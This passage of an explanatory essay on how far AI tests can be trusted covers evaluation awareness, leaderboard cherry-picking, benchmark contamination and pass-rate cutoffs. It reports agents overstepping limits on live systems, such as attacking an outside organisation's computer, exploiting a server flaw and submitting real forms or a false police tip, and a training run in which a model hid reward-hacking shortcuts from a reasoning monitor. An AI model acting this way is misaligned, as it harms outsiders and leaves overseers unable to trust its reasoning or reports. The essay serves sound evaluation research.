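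In OpenAI's later *How we measure alignment*, however, models that did a lot of metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that this is partly because of what the model thinks the test is for. For example, a model that takes a warning for part of a puzzle might try to get past it, while one that thinks someone is checking its obedience would stop. Comparing tests with real use can't establish the cause by itself, because the two sets of cases may differ in other ways. But the result does mean that evaluation awareness can make test results too pessimistic as well as too optimistic, so subtracting a fixed amount can't correct for it.

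In the same study, models that scored better on the test also tended to behave better in real use. If a developer's release rule is that a new model must do no worse than the last one, the test only has to rank the two correctly. But a rule that the model must fail in fewer than 1% of cases works only if the failure rate in the test matches the rate in real use.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, points out that a good test result should reassure people only if the test would probably have caught a bad model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is seriously misaligned, and an aligned model always passes. If the test catches 90% of misaligned models, a pass lowers the chance to about 1%. If it catches only 30% because models recognise that they are being tested, a pass lowers the chance to about 7%.

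Nobody knows what share of a model's misbehaviour tests catch. In a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results of the alignment assessment. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

### When the test is connected to the real world

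A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat something real as part of a test. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 was doing a hacking exercise that accidentally had internet access. It broke its intended target, tried eight times to quit, and then attacked an uninvolved organisation's computer. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, only 1% of the model's reasoning blocks raised the possibility that the computer might belong to an outsider. When Anthropic later questioned the model, it always described the computer as part of the exercise.

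Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described milder cases, some on US government websites. Most began when something went wrong during a task and Claude looked for a way round it instead of stopping. During one evaluation, a university's public analysis tool gave an error, and Claude Mythos Preview exploited a flaw in the server to finish its calculations. In another case, an unreleased model submitted a real government form after losing the practice copy, as Search Engine Journal reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Neither problem could have appeared in a test with one question and one reply.

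Anthropic says these cases had minimal impact. They show that agents sometimes overstep on live websites even when nobody is trying to provoke them. But they happened in Anthropic's own tests and internal work, so we can't tell from them how often customers' agents do the same.

In response, Anthropic cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders, but customers' agents use the live internet, so the tests now resemble real use less closely. Simulated websites could replace live access if they are convincing enough. OpenAI warns that newer models are getting better at noticing inconsistencies in simulated tools, so a simulation that convinces one model may not convince the next.

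Behaviour in real use is not easy to measure either, because someone has to notice the failure. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was practising on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic didn't find the tip until 28 September, in records of its own tests. The police had received it the day it was sent, but their system had marked it as spam. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, the US government has required AI companies since October to notify the people affected by such incidents, but companies can only do this for the incidents they find.

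## What happens when AI models are optimised for the test?

AI developers use tests while building a model and when deciding whether to release it. They compare versions by their scores, and during training they reward the model for passing automatic checks. Both practices can improve the model, but they can also raise its scores without making it better for its users.

A developer can raise a score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result, or by training, sometimes unintentionally, on material that resembles the test. Training can also reward the model for passing a check in a way the check's designers did not intend. The best way to tell these effects from real improvement is a second test of the same ability that was not used in developing the model. A model that has really improved should do better on both.

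### Picking the best of 27 versions

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor enters a prompt, sees replies from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into scores similar to chess ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers. They found that a few developers tested many versions of a model privately and published the score of only one. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. It then published one model, which took second place, according to the paper's conference version.

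Testing many versions of a model raises the best score even if the versions are identical, because each score depends partly on which visitors vote. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069. The margin of error was about 20 points on each score, so chance easily explains the gap. But four other models ranked between the two scores, and a developer who could publish only the higher score would have passed them without improving the model.

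With a margin of error that size, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average. Real versions differ, so some of the gain is genuine. If the versions' true scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, and luck added an error with the same standard deviation, the best of 27 would score about 28 points above the average version, and half of that lead would be luck.

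The site's operators, now called Arena, put the bonus from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. They said it shrinks to nothing as new visitors vote on the published model. Their estimate is more believable than the paper's simulated gains, because those depend on an assumed spread of scores. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for those gains, with about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

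However, new votes remove only the luck, and the developer has still picked the version that the site's visitors like best, which may not be the best one for other users. Arena regards this selection as useful because it helps developers find their best models. But GPT-4o's sycophantic update also did well with the users who tried it before release.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, complained that the operators' first responses skipped over the cherry-picking. Arena has since said that any developer may test several versions. If a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, Arena planned to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. By September 2025 the site, then called LMArena, had a policy of listing only generally available models. That stops developers from getting a ranking for a special version that customers can't use, but they can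 still test many versions first.

Several of the researchers, including Singh, work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, so they have a stake in its rules. Still, the effect of picking the best score follows from arithmetic, and Arena disputes how large it is, not whether it exists.

### Training on material like the test

Developers whose models appear on the site also collect visitors' prompts, some of which recur. In one sample, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To see how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with different shares of Arena data. An AI judge compared each copy's replies with those of another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. The researchers also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects.

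| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on Arena's prompts more than doubled, while the exam results fell slightly. Arena objected that the experiment used a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge, so it doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters. The exam results also don't prove that the model failed to improve at conversation in general, because a model could become much better at conversation without learning any more chemistry. Conversations from a different website would have been a better check.

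### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a fault and the code as it was before someone fixed it, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI published the collection in August 2024, after engineers had removed unsuitable tasks from an earlier version, and AI developers regularly quoted their scores on it when they released models.

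OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gave two reasons for dropping the benchmark, one of which was that its tests rejected correct answers. Engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the task description did not specify, such as a function's name. In another 18.8%, they checked for features missing from the description.

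That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the full 500. A model that failed all of these and solved everything else would score about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, which left little room to measure progress.

The other reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks or their answers in training. The projects are public, so model developers can collect their fixes from the internet as training text without intending to cheat. OpenAI had GPT-5 question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each task over 15 turns. All the models could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the task description, for at least some tasks.

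GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description never clearly asked for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned about the setting from the project's release notes. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score rose over the previous six months. OpenAI did not measure how the models would have scored without contamination, so we can't tell how much of that rise was real. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* results page.

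Contamination and the rejection of correct answers have different consequences depending on what a developer uses the test for. If the developer wants to know whether a model is good enough to sell, contamination lets a weak model pass. If it wants to know whether a model is capable enough to need stronger safeguards, contamination makes the developer more cautious than necessary, while rejecting correct answers could leave a dangerous model below the threshold.

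### Code that passes and code that people accept

Even a sound test of this kind checks only whether code works. A software project's maintainers, who decide which changes to merge, also care whether other people can read the code and safely alter it later. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments by METR in which models with high scores on such tests often wrote changes that maintainers would not accept.

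Lu and colleagues work for Cognition, which sells an AI programmer called Devin. For their benchmark, maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks and the rules for marking them, spending more than 40 hours on each task. A solution gets no marks if it breaks any rule the maintainer considers essential for acceptance. Otherwise, its score depends on which of the weighted rules it meets, including rules on style and readability.

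One task asks for a single function to print every warning in a program. For warnings that run over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. Users would see the same output, so the code would pass a test of its behaviour. It fails the maintainer's rules because if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line of these warnings would go to the new place.

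In October 2026, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced tasks from more projects and 43% more rules that can reject a solution. The model solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than those in version 1.1. The table shows six of the eight models that Cognition scored on both versions.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
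| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 (Cognition's own model) | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

Every score fell, as expected with larger tasks and stricter marking. But SWE-2 lost more than half its score and dropped from third of the eight models to sixth, while Opus 5.5 lost only a sixth of its score. Cognition may have tuned SWE-2 to the kind of task in its earlier benchmark, or SWE-2 may equally perform well on short tasks and badly on long ones. Testing SWE-2 on new tasks of the same size as the old ones, marked just as strictly as those were, would distinguish between the two explanations.

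Models have improved at writing code that works, including on tasks they can't have memorised. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes 65 tasks drawn from the data company's private code and graded with hidden tests. The best agent solved 62 of them in at least one of three attempts. That is far above the best FrontierCode score, but the comparison exaggerates the difference between working code and acceptable code, because the tasks are different and three attempts give an agent more chances to pass, just as resubmitting a rejected batch does for a manufacturer.

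### Where the cutoff falls

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a pass rate depends on the cutoff. The benchmark has 77 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip or comparing products. An AI judge marks each part of the work from 1 to 5, and the weighted average gives a score out of 100%. A task passes if it scores at least 85% and no part gets less than 3.

Huang and colleagues then recalculated the pass rates at other cutoffs, using the same work from 19 combinations of a model and the software that lets it act as an agent.

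| Cutoff | Tasks passed, all 19 systems | Tasks passed, Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 53.9% | 85.7% |
| 80% | 44.1% | 75.3% |
| 85% | 31.7% | 54.5% |
| 90% | 18.4% | 33.8% |
| 95% | 7.4% | 11.7% |

The ranking of the systems hardly changes for cutoffs between 75% and 90%, so a buyer who only wants the best system can choose almost any cutoff in that range. But a developer or customer who requires, say, half of all tasks to pass would accept Opus 5.5 at a cutoff of 85% and reject it at 90%.

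Ranking systems by pass rate can also give a different order from ranking them by average score. One system, GPT-6 Sol running in software called Qwen Code, came seventeenth of 19 by average score but eighth by pass rate. This can happen when a system's work is uneven. A system that scores 95% on a third of tasks and 50% on the rest averages 65% and passes a third of them. One that scores 80% on every task has a much better average but passes none. A customer with time to finish nearly complete work might prefer the consistent system, while one who can easily discard bad work might prefer the uneven one.

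The results show what a developer could gain by aiming at a cutoff, but not how developers would respond to one, since the researchers only rescored existing work. Opus 5.5 scored between 75% and 85% on 24 of the 77 tasks, with no part below 3. Adding 10 percentage points to each of those scores would raise its pass rate from 55% to 86%, but its average score by only about 3 points. Improving the model's worst work wouldn't raise the pass rate unless that work reached 85%. If developers did aim at the cutoff, we would expect later models' scores to cluster just above 85%.

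### When training penalises what the monitor reads

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. A model rewarded for making a program pass its tests might repair the program, but it might also alter the tests or write code that works only for the tested cases. Both shortcuts earn the same reward as a real repair, so training can make them more common.

Developers can often catch shortcuts by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that, in one training run, Google accidentally penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning, because a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also applied to the reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

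Anyone who looked only at the reasoning would have thought the penalty had removed most of the problem. If the shares refer to all the shortcuts the model took, it mentioned 88.8% of them before the penalty and 63.6% after, which by itself would reduce the visible shortcuts by only 28%. The rest of the fall in visible shortcuts may be because the model took fewer of them, or because it wrote less about shortcuts it never took. But the penalty clearly made the reasoning a worse guide to the model's behaviour.

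Suppose a developer will release a model only if its reasoning mentions a shortcut in fewer than 1% of tasks. A model that takes shortcuts in 1.5% of tasks and mentions 88.8% of them will mention one in 1.33% of tasks, so it fails. If training cuts the share of shortcuts it mentions to 63.6%, the figure drops to 0.95% and the model passes, though it takes as many shortcuts as before. The lower figure is also more reassuring than it should be, because the shortcuts are now harder to find.

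A gate of this kind can therefore be useful as long as training doesn't reward or penalise the reasoning, and Dragan and Popa cite the accident to illustrate why Google doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. The exact figures come from a single run and may not apply to other models. But the mechanism doesn't depend on anything peculiar to Google's training, since a model can avoid a penalty on mentioning shortcuts either by not taking them or by not mentioning them.

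A milder version can occur without any penalty. If a developer trains several versions of a model and releases the one whose reasoning shows the fewest shortcuts, it may be choosing the version that mentions shortcuts least rather than the one that takes the fewest. This is the same kind of selection as on Chatbot Arena, except that the developer may be misled as well as its customers.

Models may also perform worse when they hide their reasoning. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's safety report, the released model's reasoning is readable by default. The model can often evade a monitor when it has a motive to, but it then does worse on hard tasks. Monitoring the reasoning should therefore work best on hard tasks, where the model most needs to write down what it is doing.

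### Hidden tests, fresh tasks and untouched measures

Hiding part of a test is the most common defence. SWE-bench Verified hid its tests from the models, but this helped little because the fixes were public. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, a harder collection, also hides some of its tasks, which come from the unpublished code of start-ups. Its public tasks come from projects with licences that may discourage developers from training on the code. OpenAI tried its questioning method on SWE-Bench Pro and also found contamination, but much less often, and no model could recite a complete fix.

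A model can also find the answer during the test. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the centre had to remove each project's history of changes and block access to GitHub, the site that hosts the projects. Otherwise an agent could have looked up the fix instead of writing it.

MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, has a different weakness. Models must rebuild a whole program without its source code and then pass hidden tests. Three of its 25 programs are private, but the programs are open-source, so models may have seen the original code in training. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, the researchers found no sign that memorisation dominated the results, but could not rule out that it helped.

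Secrecy doesn't prevent a developer from submitting many versions and keeping the best. Singh and colleagues therefore want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. With three identical models, luck would add about 9 points to the best score on average, and with 27 it would add about 20. Publishing every score would be even more useful, because readers could see how many versions a developer had tried and how much their scores varied.

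Secrecy also makes a test's faults harder to find, because outsiders can't check private tasks for the kind of errors that spoiled SWE-bench Verified. They have to trust the tasks' owner. Cognition and Snowflake both build coding agents and test them on their own private benchmarks. Cognition did publish a result in which its model did badly, which is somewhat reassuring.

Fresh tasks deal with contamination more directly, since no model can have trained on an answer that did not exist yet. But results are hard to compare over time, because new tasks may be harder or easier than the old ones. Running the same models on both sets, as Cognition did, helps only if the two sets are similar in everything but age. If tasks depend on current web pages, scores can also change after the work is finished. When Huang and colleagues rescored the same work 30 days later, its average score had fallen from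 69.0% to 61.4%, because the pages it cited had changed. On such tasks, a new model and an old one therefore have to be tested and scored at about the same time.

There is less evidence for keeping a measure out of training, and it comes largely from Google's accident and experiments like the one with Arena data. Keeping a measure out is also hard to sustain. A developer that uses a reserved test to find a fault in its model will want to fix the fault and run the test again, and after several rounds it has started to select models by that test too. To avoid this, it could use each set of tasks for one release decision and then replace it. At more than 40 hours a task, replacing the 150 tasks in the first version of FrontierCode would take over 6,000 hours of skilled work each time.
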